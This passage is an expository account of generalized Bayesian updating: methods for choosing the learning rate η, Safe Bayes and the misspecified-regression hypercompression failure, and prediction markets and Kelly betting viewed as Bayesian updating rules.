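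In *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017) use a bootstrap to choose η. They give the observations random weights, find the parameter value that minimises the weighted loss, and repeat with new weights. In large samples, the resulting values have the sandwich variance. They then choose η so that the posterior contains as much information about the parameters as this collection of values. For one parameter, this gives η = V/K, which is 1/4 in the normal example. This η doesn't depend on the prior, and it adjusts automatically when the units of the loss change.

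For several parameters, Lyddon and colleagues choose η to match the total information. In the example with true variances of 4 and 1, η is the average of 1/4 and 1, or 0.625. The 95% interval for the first mean then covers it only 78% of the time, while the 95% interval for the second covers it 99% of the time.

The most direct rule aims at coverage itself. Syring and Martin proposed it in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015):

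1. Draw many resamples of the data, with replacement, and pick a trial value of η.
2. Compute the tempered posterior and its 95% interval for each resample.
3. Count how many of the intervals contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the unknown closest value.
4. If fewer than 95% do, lower η. If more do, raise it. Repeat until the figure is close to 95%.

In the normal example, this method also gives about 1/4. It is slow because every trial value requires a new posterior for each resample, and Syring and Martin recommend 200 resamples. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) adds that the search's speed depends critically on the starting value and step size. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) reduces the computation by replacing the resamples with continuous random weights. *A comparison of learning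 rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) considers the computation worthwhile because the posterior's width is then meaningful even in small samples.

However, the user has to specify which interval should have the right coverage. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) accepts this, on the grounds that a statistician with a misspecified model must choose which goals to meet.

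The bootstrap and coverage rules treat the observations as independent, so, like bagging, they miss the streaks in the streaky coin example. The correct η there is again about 1/4, but both rules would give a value close to 1.

### Whether tempering improves forecasts

In the normal example, correcting the interval for the mean hardly changes the forecasts. When the prior is vague, the forecast for the next measurement has variance

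1 + 1/(ηn)

With 100 observations, this is 1.01 under Bayes' rule and 1.04 with η = 1/4, still far below the true variance of 4.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that this is typical. For any fixed range of learning rates that excludes zero and infinity, every η in the range leads to almost the same forecast as the data accumulate, the one from the single best-fitting parameter value. The theorem's main condition is that the posterior concentrates around one value; the model doesn't have to be true. In a simulation with normal data, they tried learning rates from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000 data sets. Once η exceeded roughly 1/√n, the accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed.

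Small samples are an exception. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, three tosses will all be tails in about 6% of cases. After three tails, a reasoner with a very large η would give heads a probability of zero and suffer infinite log loss at the next head. Any moderate η would avoid this. The result also doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate, or the tie between 0.4 and 0.6, where there is no single value to concentrate on. In the tied case, a low η improves forecasts while it delays the false certainty.

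Since so many learning rates forecast equally well, choosing one by its forecasts is unreliable. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) used cross-validation to choose η in simulated regressions. When the model was correct, the chosen η was effectively infinite in about half of the large data sets. When the model left out a relevant variable, the chosen η shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. On samples from a US wage survey, the chosen η was effectively infinite however they specified the model.

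The normal example suggests why η shrinks so fast in the misspecified regressions. Raising the forecast's variance from 1 to the true value of 4 requires 1/(ηn) to equal 3, so η must be 1/(3n). The forecasts then have the right spread, but only because the reasoner has discarded nearly everything it learned about the mean. After a million measurements, it would be as unsure of the mean as if it had seen a third of one measurement. McLatchie and colleagues describe a proposal by Wu and Martin that avoids this by tempering each hypothesis's forecast as well as the posterior. Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power 1/4 and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 4, so in this example a single η of 1/4 corrects both the belief about the mean and the forecasts.

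Ray and colleagues also work out how fast η can shrink before it damages the estimate. The distance between the tempered posterior's mean and the maximum likelihood estimate is of order 1/(ηn), while the estimate's sampling error is of order 1/√n. The distance is negligible compared with the sampling error only if η is much larger than 1/√n. Suppose the prior for a mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the model correctly assumes that the measurements have variance 1, and 10,000 measurements average 1. The standard error is 0.01.

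| η | Posterior mean | Distance from the data's average, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 0.01, which is 1/√n | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.909 | 9 |

When η is below the 1/√n threshold, the posterior can still narrow and approach a normal shape, but its mean stays too close to the prior. If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, the posterior doesn't even narrow, and its shape continues to depend on the prior. Coarsening deliberately uses an η that shrinks this fast. A fixed η of 1/4 avoids these problems, since it exceeds 1/√n once there are more than 16 observations.

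### Cold posteriors in neural networks

A posterior with η above 1 is called cold, by analogy with physics, because 1/η acts like a temperature. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks, which average the forecasts from many possible settings of a network's weights, predicted better with cold posteriors than with Bayes' rule. Their cold posteriors sharpened the prior as well as the likelihood. The result was surprising because misspecification was supposed to call for an η below 1.

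Most explanations since then have held that the usual likelihood undercounts the evidence. Laurence Aitchison pointed out in 2021 that the builders of standard image collections often keep only pictures on which several people agreed. If three people had to choose the same label independently, the probability of that label appearing is the cube of the probability that one person chooses it. Updating with an η of 3 is then Bayes' rule with the correct likelihood. In the same year, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each picture. When they turned augmentation off, cold posteriors were largely unnecessary.

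McLatchie and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern isn't specific to neural networks, because forecasts in their simple models also improve as η rises and then level off. Their theorem can't be used to confirm this, because neural networks never satisfy its assumptions. Many different settings of the weights produce the same forecasts, so the posterior has no single value to concentrate on.

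## Safe Bayes and the failure it was built to repair

McLatchie and colleagues' finding that tempering hardly changes forecasts applies to posteriors that have concentrated around one value. In ordinary linear regression, a misspecified posterior can take a long time to concentrate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe an experiment in which Bayes' rule first moves away from a very good hypothesis that was in the class from the start. They repair the failure with Safe Bayes, which chooses the learning rate η from the data.

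### Fifty predictors where four would do

The task is to predict a number y from up to 50 predictors. The hypothesis class combines 51 models. The smallest uses no predictors, the next uses only X₁, the next X₁ and X₂, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumes that y is a constant plus a weighted sum of its predictors plus normal noise, and that the noise variance is the same whatever the predictors' values. The reasoner must learn the weights and the variance. The prior gives smaller models more probability, with about 3% on the model with four predictors and less than 0.1% on the largest.

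In the control version, this class contains the truth. The predictors are independent normal variables with variance 1, and

y = 0.1 · (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise, with noise variance 1/40

In the misspecified version, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, y and all the predictors are exactly 0. On tails, y follows the same formula as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, but half the points have no noise, which no hypothesis in the class allows.

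The closest hypothesis uses four predictors with the correct weights and a noise variance of 1/40. It gives the right average value of y for every input, so no other hypothesis has a smaller squared error. Its noise variance also equals its average squared error. It could therefore suit anyone who wants good predictions and a correct estimate of their accuracy, even though it is wrong about the noise.

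Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. In the control version, Bayes' rule did very well, and allowing 100 predictors instead of 50 made almost no difference. In the misspecified version, the posterior favoured models with more and more predictors as the data came in. Until about 100 observations, the squared error was roughly three times that of the closest hypothesis, and the Bayesian predictions implied smaller errors than actually occurred. Performance then slowly recovered. With 100 predictors, recovery took a much larger sample. A prior that gave all 51 models equal weight produced indistinguishable results.

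The damage here comes from points that lie exactly on the true curve, rather than from the outliers that often ruin a regression. Grünwald and van Ommen call the points on the curve "in-liers". A simpler version of the experiment fits polynomials to data whose true average is always zero. Bayesian inference on the noisy points alone predicted very well, but adding the noiseless points made the fitted curve swing wildly.

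Counting the weights suggests why. About 50 of the first 100 observations are noisy. Fifty adjustable weights can fit 50 noisy points almost perfectly, and if the constant is zero, every such fit also passes through all the noiseless points. The reasoner can then explain all 100 observations with very little noise, which raises the likelihood enough to outweigh the prior's preference for small models. In the control version, all 100 points are noisy, and 50 weights can't fit them that closely. The near-perfect fits disappear once the noisy points clearly outnumber the weights, which takes about twice as many observations with 100 predictors.

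### How bad hypotheses can forecast well together

Many different settings of the weights fit the same 50 noisy points but give different predictions for new inputs. The posterior spreads over all of them, so the predictive distribution averages many forecasts. This average can have a lower log loss than the closest hypothesis even when every forecast in it is much worse.

To see how, let the unit of variance be that of the closest hypothesis, so that the noisy points have variance 2 and the noiseless ones 0. Suppose that each of the complex hypotheses assumes a noise variance of 0.5. At the noiseless points they all correctly predict 0. At a noisy point, their predictions scatter around the right value with a variance of 1.5. If we treat the scatter as normal, the average log losses are as follows:

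| Forecast | Noiseless point | Noisy point | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest hypothesis | 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| One complex hypothesis, drawn at random | 0.57 | 4.07 | 2.32 |
| Average of the complex hypotheses | 0.57 | 1.77 | 1.17 |

A single complex hypothesis does badly at noisy points because its predictions there are narrow and usually wrong. The average of such hypotheses is wide at those points, because their predictions differ there, and narrow at zero, where their predictions agree. Its variance therefore depends on the input, as the true variance does, even though each hypothesis in the class has constant variance.

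The averaged forecast can have lower log loss than the closest hypothesis even if its centre is wrong. Suppose the complex hypotheses' predictions at noisy points centre on a value that is typically off by 0.7, and the averaged forecast has a variance of 2.5 there. Its overall log loss is 1.22, still well below the closest hypothesis's 1.42, but its squared error is higher. For a single hypothesis with a given noise variance, lower expected log loss always means lower squared error. This isn't true of averages, so a Bayesian can forecast well by log loss and badly by squared error.

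Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single hypothesis is, and benign otherwise. This is essentially the distinction between non-trivial and trivial misspecification in the coin examples. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its hypotheses, misspecification can only be benign. The regression class isn't convex. Averaging two sets of weights gives another set of weights, but averaging two normal forecasts with different centres gives a distribution that isn't normal and can have two peaks.

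The Bayesian soon abandoned the good mixtures of coins, but in the regression the posterior remains a mixture for much longer because so many hypotheses fit about equally well.

### An event with a probability below e⁻³⁰

Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the Bayesian's total log loss is lower than that of the best single hypothesis. The name comes from data compression, where a lower log loss means a shorter code. In a typical run, the Bayesian gained most of its advantage at the noiseless points and did slightly worse than the closest hypothesis at some of the others. After about 90 observations, its total log loss was at least 30 nats lower.

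If the class contained the truth, this would be nearly impossible. Suppose that hypothesis i generated the data, and let m(x) be the probability that the Bayesian gave to them. The average of m(x)/p(x | i) is then

Σₓ p(x | i) · m(x)/p(x | i) = Σₓ m(x) ≤ 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches e^K with probability at most e^(−K). The Bayesian should therefore expect to beat the true hypothesis by 30 nats in fewer than one in ten trillion runs. A reasoner usually can't apply this test directly, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is closest, but the result shows how badly the data contradict its assumptions.

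The regret bound only limits how much worse the Bayesian can do than a given hypothesis, so it permits hypercompression. If the closest hypothesis has a reasonable share of the prior, the Bayesian's log loss can't stay far above that hypothesis's. When this failure occurs and the posterior keeps putting little weight on the closest hypothesis, it must therefore be forecasting about as well or better by mixing others.

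Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 examples fail for a different reason. Their class contains the truth, but the prior gives extremely little weight to hypotheses near it, so the regret bound is too loose to help. Grünwald and van Ommen explain in their supplementary material that no learning rate can repair this and that the remedy is a better prior. In the regression problem, the failure occurs even when the prior puts almost all its weight on the closest hypothesis.

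Hypercompression is a problem for someone who wants accurate predictions of y or wants to know which predictors matter. It does no harm to someone who cares only about log loss, such as a gambler or the designer of a compression program. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that Bayes' rule works well for such a person even under misspecification.

### Why a small learning rate prevents it

The calculation above fails under misspecification, where the average likelihood ratio can exceed 1. Safe Bayes relies on the same remedy as Kleijn and van der Vaart's proof, which is to raise the ratio to a power below 1. Let rᵢ be the probability that hypothesis i gave to an observation, divided by the probability that the closest hypothesis gave to it. The requirement, known as the central condition, is that for every hypothesis i

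average of rᵢ^η ≤ 1

where the average is over the true distribution.

If the condition holds, no mixture can beat the closest hypothesis in the tempered calculation. For any weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

average of ln( Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ^η ) ≤ ln( Σᵢ wᵢ · average of rᵢ^η ) ≤ 0

Grünwald and van Ommen also give the condition a more intuitive interpretation. Multiply the true probability of each observation by rᵢ^η, and call the result the reweighted version of hypothesis i:

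1. The reweighted probabilities add up to at most 1. If they fall short, we can assign the remainder to an extra outcome that never happens, which makes each reweighted hypothesis a proper probability model.
2. For the closest hypothesis, r is always 1, so its reweighted version is the true distribution. The reweighted class therefore contains the truth.
3. Applying Bayes' rule to the reweighted class gives the tempered posterior for the original class, because the true probabilities and the closest hypothesis's probabilities are common factors that cancel.

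Tempering with a small enough η gives the same posterior as applying Bayes' rule to the reweighted class, where the problem is realizable, so the convergence theorems for realizable problems apply. Tempering doesn't require writing down the reweighted class, which would take knowledge of the true distribution. However, it slows learning by a factor of roughly 1/η.

We can calculate the threshold for a simplified version of the regression. Fix the noise variance at 1, the value for the closest hypothesis, and consider a rival whose prediction differs from the closest hypothesis's by d at the noisy points. At the noiseless points both predict 0, so r = 1. At the noisy points, where the true variance is 2, the average of r^η is

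e^( ηd² · (η − 1/2) )

With η = 1 and d = 1, this is 1.65, and the average over both kinds of point is 1.32. With η = 1/2 or less, it never exceeds 1 for any d. If the reasoner must also learn the noise variance, the condition can fail at every η, because a hypothesis with almost no noise gives the noiseless points an enormous probability density. Grünwald and van Ommen note that a modified version of the argument still works when the threshold is zero.

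The central condition also explains why tempering doesn't prevent false certainty between tied hypotheses. For a fair coin and heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the average of r^η is (1.5^η + 1.5^(−η))/2, which is above 1 for every positive η, so the condition fails.

### The Safe Bayes algorithm

Since the threshold depends on the unknown truth, the reasoner has to choose η from the data. Grünwald (2012), in *The Safe Bayesian*, proposed selecting the rate with the smallest cumulative loss when the reasoner predicts each observation with a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. In the regression experiments, the procedure was as follows:

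1. Make a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values, starting at 1 and dividing by the cube root of 2 each time until they reached 1/256.
2. For each η on the grid, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Compute the log loss of every hypothesis on the next observation, and average these losses using the posterior weights. This is the loss to expect from a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior.
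4. Add up these expected losses over all the observations.
5. Choose the η with the lowest total. If several are tied, choose the largest.

The more obvious approach would be to add up the log loss of the predictive distribution. The two scores for an observation x differ only in the order of two operations:

ordinary log loss: −ln( Σᵢ wᵢ · p(x | i) )

Safe Bayes: Σᵢ wᵢ · ( −ln p(x | i) )

The ordinary score averages the forecasts before taking the logarithm, so it rewards hypotheses that forecast well together. In the illustration above, it would be 1.17 per observation for the complex hypotheses and 1.42 for the closest hypothesis, so it would favour the learning rate that causes the problem. The Safe Bayes score for the complex hypotheses is 2.32. A posterior can get a low Safe Bayes score only by putting most of its weight on hypotheses that forecast well individually.

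Grünwald and van Ommen tested this reasoning in a second experiment, which always used all 50 predictors and a prior that pulled their weights toward zero. In this setup, called ridge regression, lowering η has the same effect on the average weights as strengthening the pull. Statisticians often choose the strength by maximising the probability of the data, which amounts to minimising the total ordinary log loss. That method was among the best when the model was correct, but it failed when half the points were noiseless. Choosing η by cross-validation with log loss also failed. Cross-validation with squared error gave good predictions but no indication of how accurate they were.

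A variant of Safe Bayes scores the single hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior averages. Like the original, it can't improve its score by mixing hypotheses, and it often needs less data. However, its choice of learning rate depends on how the user expresses the parameters. For example, averaging variances gives a different hypothesis than averaging standard deviations.

### Results and guarantees

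In the misspecified version of the main experiment, both variants of Safe Bayes predicted far better than Bayes' rule and soon settled on the right number of predictors. They needed about twice as many observations as in the control version to reach the same accuracy, as we'd expect when half the points carry almost no information. Allowing 100 predictors hardly affected them. When the model was correct, they did slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

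In ridge regression, Safe Bayes had a smaller squared error than Bayes' rule even when the model was correct, which surprised Grünwald and van Ommen. They traced this to the prior, which favored much larger weights than the true ones. When they drew the true weights from the prior, Bayes' rule did at least as well as any other method, though Safe Bayes was close behind with an η of 1/2 or 1/4. Some of the benefit of a small η may therefore come from correcting a poor prior.

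The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experiments might suggest. Grünwald's theorem shows that belief converges on the closest hypothesis if the prior gives enough weight to its neighbourhood and if there is a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same observation. Normal models with unrestricted means violate the second condition. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final posterior, which people would normally use. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that neither restriction is necessary, but they acknowledge that relying on Safe Bayes to find a suitable η "requires a leap of faith".

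A practical drawback is that the chosen η depends on the order of the observations, even when the order means nothing. Two analysts with the same data sorted differently could reach different posteriors.

### Other regressions and real data

De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, extended this work to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They prove that some positive η satisfies the central condition under three assumptions:

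- The parameters and inputs stay within limits that keep the model's predicted averages away from extreme values.
- Very large outcomes are exponentially rare. Yes-or-no outcomes meet this condition automatically.
- The class contains the correct average outcome for every input, so that only the noise is misspecified.

They think the first assumption is mainly a mathematical convenience and suspect that the third is often unnecessary. The second is essential because the condition can fail if the outcomes have heavy tails.

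For a normal model with a fixed variance, they show the threshold is the model's variance divided by the true variance. In the earlier normal example, the threshold is 1/4, which is also the η that corrects the interval's coverage.

The Bayesian lasso, a prior that favors models with most weights close to zero, succeeded on Grünwald and van Ommen's original data. It failed when De Heide and colleagues replaced the predictors with sine and cosine waves of a single input, again with half the points at (0, 0). The horseshoe, a newer prior with the same purpose, also failed, but the lasso did much better with an η chosen by Safe Bayes. In a similar logistic regression, an η of 1/8 did better than Bayes' rule, but the researchers chose that value themselves.

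They also predicted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and nitrogen dioxide levels in London from the time and date. The mean squared errors on held-out data were:

| Method | Seattle | London |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 6.53 | 1,169 |
| Bayesian lasso | 6.16 | 1,201 |
| Safe Bayes lasso | 6.04 | 1,142 |

Safe Bayes has the lowest error in both cases, but it improves on the ordinary lasso by only 2% and 5%, far less than in the simulations. The method is also very slow because it has to compute a new posterior for every observation at every η on the grid.

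### A comparison of four selection rules

Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin compared Safe Bayes with three other ways of choosing η in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. The others were Holmes and Walker's information matching, Lyddon and colleagues' bootstrap, and Syring and Martin's calibration of coverage. One of the tests was a regression with four predictors in which the noise depended on the first. In the most severe case, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.01 for the lowest 5% of that predictor's values, 1 for the highest 5%, and 0.1 for the rest. With 400 observations, the averages over 1,000 data sets were:

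| Rule | η | Coverage of the 95% region | Mean squared error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 0.02 |
| Safe Bayes | 0.78 | 84% | 0.02 |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 0.02 |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 0.02 |

Syring and Martin's rule did best on coverage, which they designed it to get right. When the noise was heavy-tailed but didn't depend on the predictors, Safe Bayes also reached its target, and the differences between the rules were much smaller.

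The normal example shows why Safe Bayes can leave intervals too narrow. Suppose the model assumes a variance of 1 and the prior for the mean is flat. After i measurements, the expected log loss of a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, on a new measurement x, is

½ ln 2π + ½ (x − average so far)² + 1/(2ηi)

Only the last term depends on η, and it is smallest when η is as large as possible. Safe Bayes therefore sets η = 1 for any data. When the true variance is 4, it leaves the interval as narrow as Bayes' rule does. Widening the posterior would correct the coverage, but it would also make a randomly drawn hypothesis worse on average, which Safe Bayes penalizes. Wu and Martin found the same tendency in simulations of this example, where the coverage of Safe Bayes fell as the true variance grew.

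None of the four rules helps if the closest hypothesis gives the wrong answer to the question. In another test, Wu and Martin used a misspecified logistic regression to estimate how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient is likely to report feeling better. In the most severe case, with 400 patients, each rule's 95% intervals contained the right value less than 30% of the time. Replacing the likelihood with a loss that directly targeted this threshold raised the coverage of Syring and Martin's rule to 96%. Safe Bayes reached only 62%, because it still chose an η close to 1.

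### Is the failure real, and would anyone miss it?

Real data rarely contain hundreds of identical points with no noise, and Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen". They varied it in many ways to see how much the failure depends on the details. The failure persists, on a smaller scale, if the easy points have a little noise, lie away from the origin, or follow a regression function that isn't zero everywhere. One commonly recommended prior avoids it when half the points are easy, but not when the proportion is slightly higher. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value also avoids it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) still wrote, in the first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, that whether similar failures occur in real data needed further study. The Seattle and London results suggest that they do, but two data sets with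 small improvements are weak evidence of how common or serious the problem is.

A statistician who plotted the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, would probably notice the problem at once, because half the residuals are exactly zero under the closest hypothesis. The statistician could then let the noise variance depend on the predictors, which would leave little reason to temper the likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that this is the right response for someone who wants to understand the data. Their method is meant for users who know the model is wrong but keep it because it contains a good predictor, as with spam filters that treat words as independent. For these users, a chosen η far below 1 can serve as a warning that Bayes' rule isn't finding that predictor.

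As with other model checks, someone outside the model has to interpret the residual plot. A reasoner that can't extend its hypothesis class could still use Safe Bayes, since the algorithm needs only the hypotheses the reasoner already has.

The experiments also can't establish the "inconsistency" in the paper's title, which means that the posterior never concentrates on the closest hypothesis, however much data arrives. A known theorem implies that Bayes' rule eventually recovers when the number of predictors is finite. Because recovery was slower with 100 predictors, Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never happen with infinitely many. They also prove that the infinite class violates the conditions of one of the most general consistency theorems, but those conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the posterior might still converge.

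In papers published in 2004 and 2007, Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that failure can be permanent in a related problem. Their classification task also has easy points, and the prior gives positive probability to the unique closest hypothesis, yet the posterior never concentrates on it. Grünwald and van Ommen describe that task as much more artificial than their regression, and the proof does not show that permanent failure happens in linear regression. Whether the failure is permanent matters little to most users, since predictions that stay poor until the sample is very large are a problem even if they eventually improve.

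### When the learning rate matters for prediction

In Wu and Martin's regression, the learning rate η had almost no effect on the estimated weights. With 100 observations in the most severe case, the four rules gave average values of η from 0.54 to 2.45, but the mean squared error was 0.07 for all four. This agrees with McLatchie and colleagues' theorem. With only four weights to learn, the posterior was already concentrated near the right values, and changing η affected little besides the posterior's width.

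In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, the number of weights is similar to the number of noisy points, so the posterior hasn't settled and changing η also moves its centre. In a ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, the average weights under Bayes' rule were far from the truth until about 300 observations, while a small enough η brought them close to the closest hypothesis. After Bayes' rule recovers, the learning rate should again make little difference. The theorem describes what happens with enough data, which can mean hundreds of observations.

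A small η improves these predictions partly because it keeps the estimated weights near zero, where the prior is centred, and the true weights are small or zero. But De Heide and colleagues found that an η above 1 gave the best predictions in a correctly specified logistic regression whose true weights were far from zero. Grünwald and van Ommen's grid doesn't include any η above 1.

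## Prediction markets as a rule for updating

Stacking, tempering and Safe Bayes all adjust the weights that one reasoner puts on its hypotheses. Another approach replaces the weights with traders' money and treats market prices as beliefs. If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens, someone who gives the event probability p and doesn't mind risk expects to gain by buying the ticket for less than p dollars or selling it for more. If trading stops at 60 cents because nobody wants to buy or sell any more, the price is a forecast of 0.60, though perhaps none of the traders believes exactly that.

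Market forecasts have a good record. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites a study in which markets on US presidential elections were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. But a market is a rule for updating only if we can say how its prices change as evidence arrives, and that depends on who sets the prices and how the traders bet.

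### A market maker built from a scoring rule

Ordinary betting needs two people who disagree about the same question at the same time. Hanson solves this problem by using a scoring rule to build an automatic market maker that will trade with anyone.

A scoring rule pays a forecaster an amount sᵢ(r) if they report probabilities r and outcome i occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters who believe p can't expect to earn more by reporting anything else:

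Σᵢ pᵢ · sᵢ(p) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · sᵢ(r) for every r

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief earns less on average. Paying forecasters the probability they gave to what happened is not proper. Someone who believes 0.7 would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from reporting certainty. The logarithmic rule pays b · ln rᵢ, which is log loss with the sign reversed and multiplied by a constant b. Under this rule, reporting r instead of p costs the forecaster b · KL(p‖r) on average, so only the honest report maximizes expected payment.

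Hanson's market lets many people share one scoring rule:

1. A sponsor posts starting probabilities, such as 1/N for each of N outcomes.
2. Anyone may change the current probabilities from p to p′.
3. When outcome i occurs, that trader receives b · ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ), or pays if the amount is negative.

Suppose b is 100 and a trader moves the probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.7. The trader earns 100 · ln(0.7/0.5), or $33.6, if the event happens and loses 100 · ln(0.5/0.3), or $51.1, if it doesn't. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain $8.2. Moving the market probability to 0.8 would reduce the expected gain to $5.4, so the trader stops at 0.7.

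If a second trader then moves the price down to 0.6, they lose $15.4 if the event happens and earn $28.8 if it doesn't. Together the two traders receive $18.2 or lose $22.3, as if one person had moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6. The intermediate prices cancel, so the sponsor's total cost is b · ln(final price of i / starting price of i), however many people trade. A final price can't exceed 1, so a sponsor who starts each price at 1/N never loses more than b ln N. For one yes-or-no question with b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most $69.3.

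The same market can sell tickets. Let qᵢ be the number of tickets sold so far on outcome i, and charge a buyer the increase in the cost function

C(q) = b · ln( Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b) )

The price of the next small fraction of a ticket is the slope of C:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b)

Taking logarithms gives b · ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). A buyer who moves the totals from q to q′ therefore makes a profit, if i occurs, of

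(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − (C(q′) − C(q)) = b · ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ)

which is the payment under the scoring rule. In the example, the first trader buys 84.7 tickets for $51.1, an average of 60 cents each. With b = 10, a tenth as many tickets would move the price just as far. A small b limits the sponsor's loss but lets small trades cause large price changes.

The logarithmic rule also suits a reasoner with beliefs about many related questions. If someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday, the price of rain on Monday doesn't move. Hanson proves that no other scoring rule has this property when there are at least three outcomes. Covering every combination of the basic questions doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum expected cost, but updating all the prices can become computationally impractical.

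### Trades as losses

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that a market maker like Hanson's is also a learning algorithm. In the learning problem, each of N experts incurs a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner divides its weight among the experts, and its loss is the weighted average of theirs. It has no regret if, whatever the losses are, its average loss per round exceeds the best expert's by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

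A learner who puts all the weight on the expert with the best record so far doesn't achieve this. Suppose two experts lose 1/2 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, alternating after that. The current leader always loses the next round, so the learner loses nearly every round while each expert loses about half of them.

Chen and Vaughan turn a market maker into a better learner as follows:

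1. Create one ticket for each expert.
2. After each round, sell the market maker tickets on every expert in proportion to that expert's loss, with ε tickets for a loss of 1.
3. Use the resulting prices as the weights for the next round.

With the logarithmic market maker, the weights are

wᵢ ∝ e^(−ηLᵢ), where η = ε/b and Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far

This is the formula for belief updating by loss, with a uniform prior and learning rate η.

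The limit on the sponsor's loss leads to a limit on regret. The market maker buys tickets at roughly the current prices, so it spends about ε times the learner's total loss. If expert i's ticket then paid out, it would collect ε times that expert's total loss. The difference is about ε times the regret, and it can't exceed b ln N. After allowing for price changes during each trade,

regret ≤ (b ln N)/ε + εT/b

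over T rounds. The best choice of ε makes the right side 2√(T ln N). With three experts and 10,000 rounds, that is 210, or 0.021 per round. The limit grows with T, unlike the constant ln(1/prior), because it has to cover any losses between 0 and 1 and not just log loss.

More generally, Chen and Vaughan show that every market maker with a convex cost function chooses weights that minimise past losses plus a penalty that keeps the weights from changing abruptly. Bissiri and colleagues' derivation of belief updating has the same form, with KL divergence from the prior as the penalty. A market based on the quadratic scoring rule corresponds to online gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning.

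Chen and Vaughan suggest that this connection helps explain why real markets forecast well. That seems only partly right. The theorem guarantees that the market maker responds sensibly to trades, but the trades must contain information for the forecasts to be good. The benchmark is also only the best single expert, so a learner can meet it without finding a combination of experts that forecasts better.

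### Kelly betting is Bayes' rule

Now remove the market maker and suppose that traders with fixed beliefs bet against one another on a series of events. A trader who stakes everything whenever the odds look favourable maximises expected profit but will almost certainly go bankrupt. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and with it the long-run rate of growth. At price π, a trader who believes p > π stakes the fraction

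f = (p − π)/(1 − π)

of their wealth on the event. With a belief of 0.7 and a price of 0.5, that is 40%. The trader's wealth grows by 40% if the event happens and shrinks by 40% if it doesn't. In general, and also for traders who bet against the event, wealth w becomes

w · p/π if the event happens, and w · (1 − p)/(1 − π) if it doesn't

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what follows if everyone bets this way. Measure wealth in shares that add up to 1. The traders only pass money among themselves, so their shares must still add up to 1 after the event:

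Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ/π = 1, and therefore π = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is the same formula as a Bayesian predictive distribution. A trader's new share of the wealth, wᵢ · pᵢ/π, follows Bayes' rule, with the old share wᵢ as the prior, the trader's probability pᵢ as the likelihood, and the price π as the predictive probability.

For example, suppose three equally rich traders are certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The opening price of heads is 0.5. After one head, their shares of the total wealth are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47, and the price rises to 0.553, the same forecast that the Bayesian with three coins made.

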